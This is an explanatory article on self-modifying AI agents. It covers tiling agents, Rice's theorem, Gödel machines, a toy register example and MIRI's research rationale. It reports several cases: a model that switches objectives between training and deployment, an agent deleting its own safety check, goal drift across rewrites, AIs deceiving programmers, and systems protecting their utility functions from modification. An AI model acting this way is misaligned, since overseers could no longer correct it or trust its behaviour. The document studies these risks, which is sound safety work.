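# Self-modification and whether an agent's design stays transparent after it rewrites itself

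## What can be read in an agent's design, and what self-modification changes

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program or the software that steers a warehouse robot. Its program is the set of instructions by which it chooses, and self-modification is when the agent changes that program. People who write an agent's program by hand can study it before it runs. They can trace what it would do in a given situation and sometimes prove that it will never do a certain thing. Design-time transparency is whatever designers can learn about an agent by reading its design in advance. If the agent can rewrite its instructions, the program that runs a month later may not be the one its designers studied, and what they learned may be false of the new one.

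Much of the theory on this question treats a rewrite as an agent building a successor and then replacing itself with it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) took this approach in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They looked for agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which approve further agents in turn, so that the pattern can repeat endlessly, like tiles on a floor. Under this approach, changing one line of code and building a whole new machine raise the same question of whether the earlier agent has good grounds to approve the later one.

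It also sidesteps a puzzle about identity. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that if a system goes on improving itself, new code may replace most of the old code from one generation to the next, and he asks what "self" then refers to. His answer is to think of the system as trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. (Yampolskiy keeps the word "self-modification" for changes that bring no improvement. The tiling literature uses it more broadly.)

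### Designed agents and trained agents

How much a reader can learn from a program depends a good deal on how it was made. In a designed agent, people wrote the decision procedure, the part that turns what the agent knows into an action. In a trained agent, people wrote a measure of success and an optimization routine, which adjusted the numbers in a neural network, often billions of them, until the network scored well. Those numbers encode the decision procedure, but engineers can inspect every one and still have little idea what the network will do in an unfamiliar situation.

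In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) also warn that a large enough model may implement a perfectly specified objective during training and switch to another one in deployment. They conclude that designers should build guarantees into an AI system's architecture, using parts with known properties, rather than try to impose them after training. Their theoretical argument gives a reason to think such a switch is possible, but they don't estimate how often it happens.

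Many recent agents combine an unreadable trained language model with ordinary software that people can read. The model picks the next step, and the software, which engineers call the scaffold or harness, supplies the prompts, tools, memory and control code. The model can often edit this scaffold. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent studies of self-improvement use coding agents that edit their own codebases.

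### Two registers and three edits

Design-time transparency covers both readable code, whose workings a person can follow by inspection, and inherited guarantees, which are properties that someone has established for the first agent and for every successor. A rewrite can destroy either one without destroying the other. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines the conditions under which agents maintain their properties over time, which is close to the idea of an inherited guarantee.

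Even if code is readable and has never been rewritten, there may be no guarantee of what it will do. For example, any programmer can follow a dozen lines of code that search through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. But the program will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false, and mathematicians worked on the conjecture for well over two centuries without settling it.

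A toy world can show what happens to both properties during a rewrite. It has two registers, each storing one whole number that starts at 0. The agent earns $20 if it sets them to two numbers with sum 8 and product 12, which are 2 and 6. It earns $0 if it leaves them alone, and loses $1,000 if it sets them to anything else.

Suppose the agent's program has two pieces. A search runs through pairs of numbers and proposes one, and a check then tests whether the two numbers add up to 8 and whether they multiply to 12. The program writes the pair into the registers, both numbers at once, only if it passes both tests. (If the program wrote them one after the other, it would pass through the setting 2 and 0, which costs $1,000.) The designers can prove that the agent will never lose money, because only one instruction writes to the registers, the program reaches that instruction only after a pair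 passes both tests, and every such pair earns $20. This proof doesn't depend on the search, so it would hold even if the designers had no idea how the search works, although they could not then promise that the agent will earn the $20.

The agent might rewrite itself by replacing the slow search with algebra. Two numbers with sum 8 and product 12 are the solutions of x² − 8x + 12 = 0, which are (8 ± 4)/2, so the successor finds 6 and 2 in one step. The check is unchanged, so the proof applies to the successor word for word. It would apply even if the agent had made a mistake in the algebra. With the wrong sign on 8x, the formula gives −2 and −6, whose sum is −8, so the check fails, the registers stay at 0, and the agent does not earn the $20 it might have earned.

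A different edit deletes the check. The agent could have a sensible reason for this, since the check takes time and the formula has not yet been wrong. The resulting program is shorter and easier to read than the original, but the proof is now missing its middle step. Restoring the guarantee requires a proof that the formula itself is correct, and another such proof each time a successor changes its method of search. A successor with the wrong sign in its formula now writes −2 and −6 and loses $1,000. Because a wrong answer loses much more than a right answer earns, a search that always proposes something must be right more than 50 times in 51 for the agent to make money on average without a check.

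The agent could also make the check unreadable without changing what it does, by replacing those few lines with thousands of lines of tangled arithmetic that accept exactly the same pairs. Programmers already do this deliberately. Yampolskiy describes self-modifying code that protects software from reverse engineering or hides a computer virus from detection, and he notes that these techniques change how the source looks but are not intended to change the underlying algorithm. If the scrambling tool comes with a proof that its output always gives the same answers as its input, the guarantee still holds for the successor, even though no person can follow the code. The successor is just as harmless without such a proof, but nobody can know that it is.

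For registers this simple, another way to find out is to try every possible pair, provided the tangled check always finishes. If each register holds eight binary digits, there are 65,536 pairs, and a computer can run the tangled check on all of them and compare the answers with the original's. With 64 digits per register, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, which is too many to try. Melo and colleagues make the same observation about neural networks. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its computation, so if its input has L binary digits, trying all 2^L inputs would in principle settle whether it always behaves acceptably. For any network of interest, there are too many inputs to do this in practice.

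### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no method can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether it has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. The theorem applies to properties of what a program does, not how its text looks. It therefore rules out a general tool that reads any program and reports correctly whether it is safe. LessWrong's *Rice's Theorem* gives the corollary that no fully general procedure can check whether a piece of code is free of bugs.

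Suppose a method could examine any program and determine whether it ever makes a losing write to the registers. For any program A and any input, we could build a new program B that first runs A on that input, without access to the registers, and then writes 3 and 5 to them if A finishes. B makes a losing write exactly when A finishes, so applying the method to B would reveal whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can answer that question for every program and every input (this is the halting problem), so the supposed method cannot exist.

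Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs. It rules out one method that works on all of them, but people can still prove things about a program they wrote with the proof in mind, as the designers of the register agent did. Melo and colleagues describe a general way to do this. They start from a finite set of components and operations that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it, which yields an unlimited number of systems with the property. They also describe a filter for any model that always halts. A judging function inspects each output, and if the output fails, the system returns a harmless default instead. The check on the registers is a filter of this kind, with "leave them at 0" as the default. Its judging function is easy to write because the toy world has a complete list of payoffs, but Melo and colleagues concede that writing that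 function is the main difficulty in practical applications.

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy accepts that designers need not deal with an arbitrary AI and can in theory build a particular one with the safety properties they want, but he doubts that they will. He argues that few AI researchers work on safety, most have not read its literature, and many are sceptical of the risk, so the limits that Rice discovered will probably apply in practice. This argument concerns how the field spends its effort and does not change the mathematics. It describes trained systems fairly well, since nobody chooses a neural network's weights to make its properties easy to prove.

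If a program can modify itself, we also need to ask whether a program that is safe now will be safe in its next version. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version. For example, a rule might rewrite every program so that it answers only on input 0 and runs forever on everything else. Every program that used to finish on all inputs would then lose that property. The preprint's theorem states that, under some technical conditions, if a rule destroys a property in at least one program, no algorithm can decide for all programs whether the next rewrite will change their status, meaning whether they have the property. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which applies because keeping the same status through the rewrite is itself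 a property of what a program does, and some programs have it while others do not.

Gumbau Mezquita adds that this does not show self-modifying systems to be unsafe, and that a single fixed system can still receive a certificate. But he also concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, which seems too strong. The register agent could face an endless series of puzzles with different sums and products, with each successor solving more of them than its predecessor and none allowed to edit the check. The agent's behaviour would change at every step, and the original proof would still rule out a loss for every successor. The theorem does not cover this case because its conditions exclude rules that never destroy the property. Gumbau Mezquita regards containment measures in general as sacrifices, some of them of the system's freedom to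 modify itself, and this agent has given up the freedom to edit its check. How serious that sacrifice is depends on how much of a real agent has to stay fixed.

### Formal systems and Gödel's second theorem

A check that adds and multiplies is enough for two registers. For harder problems, designers could require the agent to have a proof that an action is good before taking it, which calls for an exact definition of proof. The standard definitions below appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*.

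A formal system consists of axioms, the statements it starts from, and rules of inference, which produce new statements from old ones. A machine must be able to recognise an axiom and a correct use of a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of statements in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a machine can check a proof line by line, even if the proof was hard to find. A statement φ is provable in a system T, written T ⊢ φ, if T contains a proof of it. Provability is relative to a system, since a statement φ that T does not prove can still be proved in another system that has φ as an axiom.

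Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal system for the whole numbers. Its axioms govern addition, multiplication and the step from each number to the next. They also include induction, the principle that if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Two of the axioms are that x + 0 = x and that x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. PA can prove from these that 2 + 6 = 8 by reducing 2 + 6 to 2 + 5 plus one, then 2 + 5 to 2 + 4 plus one, and so on down to 2 + 0. A register agent that demanded proofs in PA could therefore still approve the pair 2 and 6.

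Such an agent is only as reliable as its system. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that 3 times 5 is 12, so an agent that relied on it could approve any pair. A system is sound if it proves only true statements. Soundness is stronger than consistency, because every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can still prove false statements.

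Numbers can encode statements and proofs, much as they encode text in a computer, so a formal system that can do arithmetic can also express claims about what it proves. One such claim is that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in the system, which amounts to saying that the system is consistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) states that a consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

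The theorem gives no reason to doubt that PA is consistent, and other systems, such as set theory, can prove that it is. The theorem also gives an example of a system that is consistent but unsound, namely PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, it cannot refute this axiom, so the enlarged system is also consistent, even though it proves a falsehood.

Soundness is the property that matters for an agent that builds successors. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, when all the agents in a line share the same axioms, one agent's trust in the later ones comes from a formal proof that their conclusions will be true. If the successor acts on proofs in a formal system T, its predecessor, which also reasons in T, would like to prove that whatever T proves is true. T cannot state this in one sentence, because no consistent system of this strength can define truth for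 its own language. Logicians instead use a soundness schema, an infinite set of statements of the form "if T proves φ, then φ", one for each sentence φ. When φ is 0 = 1, which T can refute, the statement is equivalent to the consistency of T, and by Gödel's theorem a consistent T cannot prove it. Löb's theorem (1955) addresses which of the other statements in the schema T can prove.

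## Seed AI and the Gödel machine: self-rewriting by design before 2011

Proposals for machines that redesign themselves are older than any attempt to apply Löb's theorem to them. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition applies to the first machine, and the argument gives no reason to think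 that later machines, which no person designed, would also meet it.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described a seed AI, which people design to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. Unlike Good's machine, which starts out better than people at everything, a seed AI starts well below them, and Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do most of the work at first. Each improvement to a seed AI could also improve the system that makes the next one. He contrasted this with human culture, where knowledge has grown quickly but the brains that produce it have stayed roughly the same. Self-improvement leads to an explosion only if each gain in ability lets the AI find enough new improvements to reach the next gain. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew at what point this would start to happen or how fast progress would be afterward.

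Yudkowsky described four stages in a seed AI's understanding of its own code. At first it can only transform code without changing the algorithm, as an optimizing compiler does. Later it understands the purpose of a piece of code and can substitute another algorithm that serves the same purpose. In the third stage it can invent algorithms and test them against simple measures of usefulness. Finally, it can add new kinds of thinking because it understands how they contribute to intelligence as a whole. What the designers learned about the original program should still hold after a correct change of the first kind, but they can rely on less of it at each later stage. He used the term self-encapsulation for the process in which the AI, rather than its programmers, becomes the cause of its own parts.

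The code of a seed AI is meant to change, but Yudkowsky wanted its goal to stay the same. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the goal architecture that he thought a benevolent AI would need. In a later essay, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he wrote of an "invariant optimization target", an aim that stays fixed while the system rewrites itself. He listed self-modification without such a target, as in directed evolution, among the ways to build something that would wipe out humanity. He also warned that a fixed target can be the wrong one. If the target is a button that users press when they are pleased, the AI may fill the solar system with ever-larger stored totals of reward. Omohundro (2008) argued that some of this stability would arise without being designed, because almost all self-improving systems would try to protect their utility functions (the rules by which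 they score outcomes) from modification.

A system designed to keep its goal also needs a way to tell whether a particular rewrite serves that goal. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed requiring the machine to prove that the rewrite does.

### How a Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own program, but only after finding a proof that the rewrite is useful. It runs in steps from 1 to T, the end of its life, and its storage holds a clock, the latest input, the latest output and the program, p. At the start, p has two parts. One is a problem solver that deals with the environment, which can be any existing learning method, good or bad. The other is a proof searcher, which runs alongside it and looks for changes to p that would provably increase utility. In the standard case, utility at step t is the total reward that the machine can expect from then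 until T:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's state, Env is its environment's state, r(t) is the reward at step t, and E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

The proofs use a formal system whose axioms the designers write into p. Hardware axioms give the effect of each instruction, for example that the pointer to the current instruction goes up by one at each step unless there is a jump. Reward axioms assign values to certain inputs and costs to instructions and outputs. Environment axioms restrict how the world may respond to the machine's actions. They can be as weak as "some computable probability distribution generates the inputs" or as strong as a complete description of a predictable world. Other axioms supply the utility function, arithmetic, probability theory, and the contents of storage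 at step 1, which include p itself. The axioms can describe p even though p contains them, because a program can contain a routine that prints the whole program.

To find proofs, the searcher runs many small programs called proof techniques, each of which writes a proof as it goes. A technique can add a line only through special instructions, which copy in an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record what a part of storage currently contains. It therefore cannot write an invalid proof. A technique can also put a candidate replacement program, called switchprog, into a reserved slot. The goal of the search is a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

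u(switch to switchprog at t₁) > u(keep running p at t₁)

The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the result takes time. The right-hand side includes both the value of the old problem solver and the benefit of any better rewrite the machine would find later, since a machine that keeps running p also keeps searching.

When a proof ends in a statement of this form, a checking routine checks that there is still time before t₁. It then changes one stored bit from 0 to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to switchprog, which may overwrite all of p, including the axioms, the proof searcher and the checking routine. The proof requirement is a gate, a test that a modification must pass before it takes effect, but a modification that passes may remove it. The machine may even replace its utility function. Schmidhuber was asked whether it could switch to a bogus function that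 promises huge rewards, and he replied that it would first have to prove that the change is useful according to the present one.

### The optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's main theorem assumes that the utility function can be written in the formal language and that the formal system is consistent. Under these conditions, it states that any rewrite the machine makes because it has proved a target theorem is globally optimal, meaning that the machine can expect more reward if it runs switchprog now than if it holds out for some other rewrite that its searcher might find later. If waiting were at least as good, the target theorem would be false, and the system would not have proved it.

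That last step requires the axiom system to be sound, not just consistent. If an axiom wrongly states that pressing a lever brings a reward, the machine can prove, without any contradiction, that it should rewrite itself to press the lever. The theorem is best read as a claim about what is optimal given the axioms, and Schmidhuber's heading for it includes the words "Given u and A", where A is the axiom system. The word "globally" refers only to a comparison between a rewrite and whatever the same searcher might have found later, so a much better program could exist that the searcher would never have reached.

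Readers also asked Schmidhuber what would stop the successor's own rewrites from being destructive. He answered that the utility of switching includes everything that happens afterwards, so a proof of the target theorem covers those rewrites too. Such a proof is demanding. If the successor keeps a proof searcher, the first machine has to reason about rewrites that the successor will make based on its own proofs, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what a system can prove about its own reliability.

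### One rewrite, step by step

The toy world with two registers can show how a rewrite happens. Suppose the environment now announces a new sum and a new product every 1,000 steps, and the machine has until the next announcement to answer. It still earns $20 for a right pair and $0 for no answer, and loses $1,000 for a wrong pair. The original solver, a search followed by the check, finishes half the puzzles in time on average, so its expected earnings are $10 per puzzle. One of the environment axioms is that every puzzle has a solution in whole numbers.

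At some point, a proof technique produces a switchprog that would replace the search with the quadratic formula, keep the check and delete the proof searcher. The technique then builds a proof about it:

1. By the hardware axioms, installing the new program takes 400 steps and solving a puzzle with it takes 50. The machine will therefore solve even the puzzle that arrives just as the switch begins.
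2. By arithmetic and the environment axioms, the formula always finds the right pair.
3. With the proof searcher gone, the program will never change again, so there are no later rewrites to consider.
4. If the machine switches at step 300,000 of a life of 1,000,000 steps, 700 puzzles remain. It will earn $20 on each, or $14,000.
5. By the reward axioms, no program can earn more than $20 per puzzle. Whatever the old program might find later, it cannot earn more than $14,000 from the same puzzles.

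This proves that switching is at least as good as waiting, without predicting what the searcher would have found. Schmidhuber allows a version of the machine that acts on this weaker result, with ≥ in place of > in the target theorem. For the strict version, the proof must also show that the old program has some chance of missing a puzzle before it finds and installs a replacement. The formula then takes over at step 300,000.

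Schmidhuber gives an even simpler example, a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. It may be easy to prove that this rewrite is worth the few steps it takes without calculating the exact gain, because the proof only has to show which of two utilities is higher.

### What the proof guarantees

Given the axioms, the designers of a Gödel machine can count on each rewrite to raise expected utility, but they may not be able to read the result, because switchprog can be any program and this kind of utility function doesn't reward clarity. They could still use a saved copy of the proof to confirm that the target theorem follows from the axioms.

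A rewrite that raises expected utility can also break a guarantee that the designers had before. In the register world, they could prove that the original program would never lose money. Suppose the searcher's only candidate is a fast guesser that has no check and is right 199 times in 200. It earns an average of $14.90 per puzzle, against $10 for the original. If the machine could also prove that waiting would bring nothing better, it would switch and then lose $1,000 about once every 200 puzzles. Schmidhuber permits utility functions that score the worst case instead of the average, so designers can ask for this guarantee to last, but they have to think of it beforehand.

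The axioms may also be false. By the reasoning in the example, the formula is never wrong, so the check never blocks anything. A switchprog that omitted the check would therefore pass the ≥ version of the test just as easily, and the machine might find that one first. If a puzzle then had a sum of 8 and a product of 13, which no two whole numbers fit, the original program would write nothing. The formula gives roughly 5.73 and 2.27, and if the new program rounds these to 6 and 2, it loses $1,000. The machine would have replaced a program that was safe with any puzzle with one that is safe only if the environment axiom is true.

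### Useful changes without proofs

The main practical objection to the Gödel machine is that most rewrites that would help it cannot be proved to help. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Even with unlimited computing power, it would miss some improvements, because any sound formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. A real machine would also miss every improvement whose proof is too long to find in its lifetime. He notes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves any rewrite beneficial.

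Search time is a serious problem. The searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to probabilities that the designers assign, and it typically gives long techniques very little. If a technique is 100 binary digits long and each digit halves its share, it gets about one step in every 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer running a billion steps a second would take around 40 trillion years to give it a single step. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can rewrite its own searcher to remove such delays, and that designers can give it a head start by adding useful theorems as axioms. But the original searcher must find the first speed-up, so the designers' head start has to be a good one.

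Schmidhuber also replies that important results such as the four colour theorem already depend heavily on automated proof search. He notes that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a typical Gödel machine will encounter a limited number of events in its lifetime. He adds that small rewrites can be much easier to prove than complete ones. If a robot's fridge is empty at 8.00 pm and the shops close at 8.30, it may be able to prove that it should leave now without having planned the best route. He also argues that humans can't do much about unprovable improvements either.

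The last reply is the least convincing, because people constantly adopt improvements that they have tested but not proved. Schmidhuber did so himself with his earlier success-story algorithm, which let a learner modify itself and periodically undid any changes that had not been followed by faster reward. He reports that such learners solved a complex task in an environment they could only partly observe, whereas his paper on the Gödel machine describes no working example. (The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, a coding agent that edits its own software, also uses tests instead of proofs.) However, the shortage of proofs makes a Gödel machine's behavior easier to predict, because a machine that never proves a target theorem keeps running the program its designers wrote.

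### Hibbard's objection

Even when the machine finds a proof, the proof may not provide certainty. Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that logical certainty is an illusion for agents acting in the world. To prove anything about its future observations, an agent must assume a prior, meaning a probability for each way the world might be before it has any evidence, and Hibbard regards these probabilities as arbitrary. Even to find a pattern in its past observations, the agent must assume that its memory is reliable, and physical memory can be corrupted. He concludes that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations, although he exempts proofs in pure mathematics. He adds that because the laws of physics are not settled, nobody can be certain even of claims about an agent's internal states, which exist in physical hardware.

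Schmidhuber had answered related questions years before Hibbard wrote. Asked whether formal proof makes sense in an uncertain world, he replied that designers only need to include the standard axioms of probability, and that people already prove many things about methods for dealing with chance. He also accepted that all physical hardware makes errors, and wrote that a realistic Gödel machine would treat its theorems as true only with some probability. A machine can therefore prove things about uncertain events, but Hibbard's difficulty remains because the proofs still depend on the probabilities in the axioms. Designers can weaken the environment axioms so that they hold in more possible worlds, but the machine can then prove fewer rewrites useful.

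Hibbard also argues that an agent which insists on logical certainty will be too inefficient to behave intelligently. He points out that AI began to succeed when researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. Instead of requiring proof, he would have designers estimate the errors in an agent's model of the world and in its utility function, and let the agent act only when they have enough confidence in both.

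His claim that proofs are no more reliable than statistics goes a little too far. An agent that relies on approximate calculations can fail because either its assumptions or its calculations are wrong. With a correct proof, only the assumptions and the hardware that checked the proof can be wrong. The difference may be small for a single decision, but a self-modifying agent may make a very long series of rewrites, and a small independent chance of error in each one adds up.

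## Why MIRI studied designed, self-improving agents

At the start of 2013, MIRI shifted its effort from strategy to technical research. Machine learning was already the most active part of AI, but MIRI's papers studied agents that acted on what they could prove and whose programs people could write out in full. MIRI's documents from 2008 to 2015 give several reasons for this choice. MIRI thought people could inspect such programs more easily, expected the first general AI to improve itself, worried about errors that accumulate over many rewrites, and wanted a problem precise enough to work on. These reasons are largely independent, so an objection to one may not affect the others.

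### Systems that people can inspect

The argument from inspection appears in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an August 2013 MIRI post by Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. Testing a system from the outside gives engineers some confidence that it will behave as intended, and seeing how it works gives them more ways to check it. Muehlhauser wrote that logic-based systems are usually easier to inspect than statistical ones, although engineers use the statistical ones more. He called this "one common view" because he found it hard to say what the field's consensus was. In a logic-based AI, people typically write the knowledge and reasoning rules by hand as logical statements with exact meanings.

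His evidence is mainly statements by engineers and AI researchers. Nusser wrote in 2009 that people who work on safety-related systems distrust neural networks, even those that are very accurate on the available data, because nobody can feasibly prove that they will do well on every possible input. Rodvold explained in 1999 that inspecting a network's numerical weights tells developers little about why it produced a certain result. Evolutionary algorithms, which create programs by random variation and selection, have a similar problem. According to Mitchell, evolved programs are often long and full of irrelevant parts, and it can be almost impossible to work out by hand which part does the job. Galliers, by contrast, argued in 1988 that anyone can examine a theory written as logical axioms and look for inconsistencies in it.

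These quotations show that specialists held the view, but they don't show how large the difference is. Muehlhauser cites no experiment comparing how well people can predict logic-based and statistical systems. He has firmer evidence on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Chip makers adopted it widely after a bug in an Intel processor cost the company $500 million, and engineers have also used it on flight control software, pacemakers and compilers. But it has serious limits. Fox pointed out in 1993 that the safety of a verified system is limited by how well its specifier can foresee the conditions in which it will run. Most projects also verify only the critical parts of a system. In one project that advocates of formal verification often cite, engineers applied formal methods to about a tenth of the system.

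Muehlhauser thought a logical AI with 200 rules might be easier to understand than a Bayesian network (a graph that links uncertain claims by probabilities) with 200 nodes, but he did not know whether the same would hold with 100,000 of each. People can at least query the network for the probability of a claim. He also asked how much a system's transparency depends on the tools people use to inspect it. Good tools might make an obscure system much clearer, but bad ones can make a system harder to understand, as in 1988, when an unclear display on the USS Vincennes was partly to blame for U.S. forces shooting down Iran Air Flight 655.

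Some trained systems are also exceptions to the rule. In *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*, Muehlhauser interviewed Tacchella, a computer scientist who had published a method with Luca Pulina in 2009 for proving that a small trained neural network will never produce an output outside set limits. The method replaces the network with a cruder function that works on ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. If the cruder function's outputs stay within the limits, so do the network's. If they don't, the method tests the network on actual inputs from the range where the cruder function exceeded the limits. If the network also exceeds them, it needs fixing. Otherwise, the cruder function was too crude, and the method repeats the calculation with narrower ranges.

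The function x(1 − x), though far simpler than any useful network, shows why narrower ranges help. When x is between 0 and 1, the function never exceeds 0.25. If the designers try to prove that it stays below 0.6 using only the fact that x and 1 − x each lie between 0 and 1, the proof fails, because the product of two such numbers could be as high as 1. The proof works if they split the inputs at 0.5. In the lower half, x is at most 0.5 and 1 − x is at most 1, so the product is at most 0.5. In the upper half the two limits are swapped, which gives the same bound. This proves that the function stays below 0.6 for every input, which testing single values could not do.

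Muehlhauser asked whether this made the network more transparent. Tacchella answered that it gave no further insight into which rule each neuron implements, although it could show users where the network goes wrong. The designers get a guarantee without readable code, which weakens the case for logic-based agents. But the guarantee covers only the size of the outputs for one fixed set of weights, so if someone retrains the network, they have to run the proof again.

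### A first system that builds the later ones

The interest in self-improvement came from an expectation about how superintelligence would arise, not from a preference for systems that people can inspect. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, thought it likely that people would specify a generally intelligent system that then creates a superintelligent one or becomes one, rather than specify a superintelligent system directly. The reliability of the final system would then depend on how well the first one reasoned about its changes. Designers cannot inspect later versions that do not exist yet, so their main chance to influence those versions is through how the first system judges its successors.

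Soares and Fallenstein compared a military drone with an artificial general that runs an entire war. Existing verification methods could ensure that the drone obeys its rules of engagement. The general would have far more freedom and come up with strategies nobody had thought of, so verifying its behaviour would be a different problem. A self-improving agent faces a similar problem when it considers a successor smarter than itself, because it cannot foresee exactly what that successor will do.

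Soares and Fallenstein thought people could leave some problems for early smarter-than-human systems to solve. These systems could take over much of the research, including the design of safer systems, if people could trust the results. But an AI with reason to deceive its programmers cannot safely take over the work of making AI trustworthy. Soares and Fallenstein therefore concentrated on what people would need to understand to build the first reliable system.

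MIRI did not predict that the first general AI would look like the agents in its papers. In October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed strategy with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and two sceptical researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In the published transcript (MIRI, 2014), Muehlhauser said that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He added that someone who thought about safety from the beginning would choose a very different architecture. He compared this with autopilot software, whose designers want guarantees about its behaviour and so don't use the architecture that would take the least effort.

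If other developers build AI in an easier way, a theory about a different kind of system may not help them. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing MIRI's results to an arbitrary project that was about to finish a dangerous AI. He intended the work for some future project, not necessarily MIRI's own, that would care about safety from the start. Steinhardt was less convinced that such an early focus on safety was necessary. He thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in development they can add safety to a system.

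Yudkowsky was also willing to include learned components. Amodei asked about a vision system, built by statistical learning, that Google might one day sell. Yudkowsky was basically happy to put one inside a safe AI, as long as people understood the learning algorithm and the system only formed beliefs. Learned policies, meaning rules for choosing actions, made him only a little nervous at the level of power they had then, but policies that govern self-modification scared him.

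Yudkowsky's reason was that an AI can discover false beliefs through observation, but it can't discover bad goals that way. If it comes to believe that things fall upwards, its predictions will fail, and the parts of it that still work can detect the error. If a rewrite changes a tenth of what it values, it will not observe anything that shows the change was a mistake. He expected only about 10% of the work on a safe AI to go into specifying how it should arrive at its values, and the other 90% to go into building the rest of the AI so that this specification kept working throughout self-improvement. On this view, much of an AI could be as opaque as the search in the register agent, as long as the part controlling its goals and its rewrites was sound.

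One alternative is to build an AI that doesn't improve itself. The group discussed systems that only answer questions, or that suggest plans the way Google Maps suggests routes. Yudkowsky thought an AI without goals might be possible but would take 50 years longer to develop than a safe AI with goals, because it couldn't help design itself. Steinhardt and Amodei answered that programmers already get help from compilers and proof assistants, which have no goals. The 50 years were a guess, and nobody offered evidence about how much such tools would help.

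### Errors that add up

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave MIRI's aim as AI whose motivations stay reliably stable while it improves itself, and for this they cited a book chapter by Yudkowsky (2008). Yudkowsky's main argument for seeking something like proof is that an AI might rewrite itself a great many times. Suppose each rewrite has a chance p of ruining the AI's goals, and that each of these chances is independent of the others. The chance that n rewrites all go well is

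(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.01% and the AI rewrites itself 10,000 times, this comes to about 37%. After 100,000 rewrites, it is about 1 in 22,000. Yudkowsky had in mind a billion rewrites. For an AI to have a 99% chance of getting through that many, p could be no more than about 1 in 100 billion.

Simple testing cannot establish such a low rate. To be 95% confident that failures are rarer than 1 in 100 billion, engineers would need about 300 billion independent tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble the situations the AI will face later. Yudkowsky said he trusted statistical guarantees only for what they guarantee. He described an AI that aims to make people smile and at first can do so only by making them happy. It might pass 10,000 tests in a row, then gain the power to produce smiling faces directly and stop making people happy.

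Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI implausibly brittle. They doubted that a system with such a crude grasp of the difference between happiness and a smile could have made people happy in the first place. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference and that the programmers had misunderstood its goal. Soares and Fallenstein give a real example of an unexpected solution. In 2002, Bird and Layzell described a genetic algorithm whose task was to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. A test on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this possibility.

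If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance that 100 rewrites would all succeed would be only 37%. Risk does not accumulate this way when every rewrite is justified by a proof from the same axioms. If the axioms are true and the checker works, a theorem is true whether its proof has ten steps or ten billion, so a 1% chance that the axioms are false is still 1% after any number of rewrites.

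Yudkowsky proposed proving theorems about the AI's own reasoning, at least at first, rather than about the outside world, which he considered a bad fit for logic. The AI's reasoning runs on a computer chip, where the same instructions almost always have the same effect. For example, engineers might prove that a rewrite will not make the AI worse at revising its probabilities in response to evidence, even though those probabilities could still turn out to be misleading.

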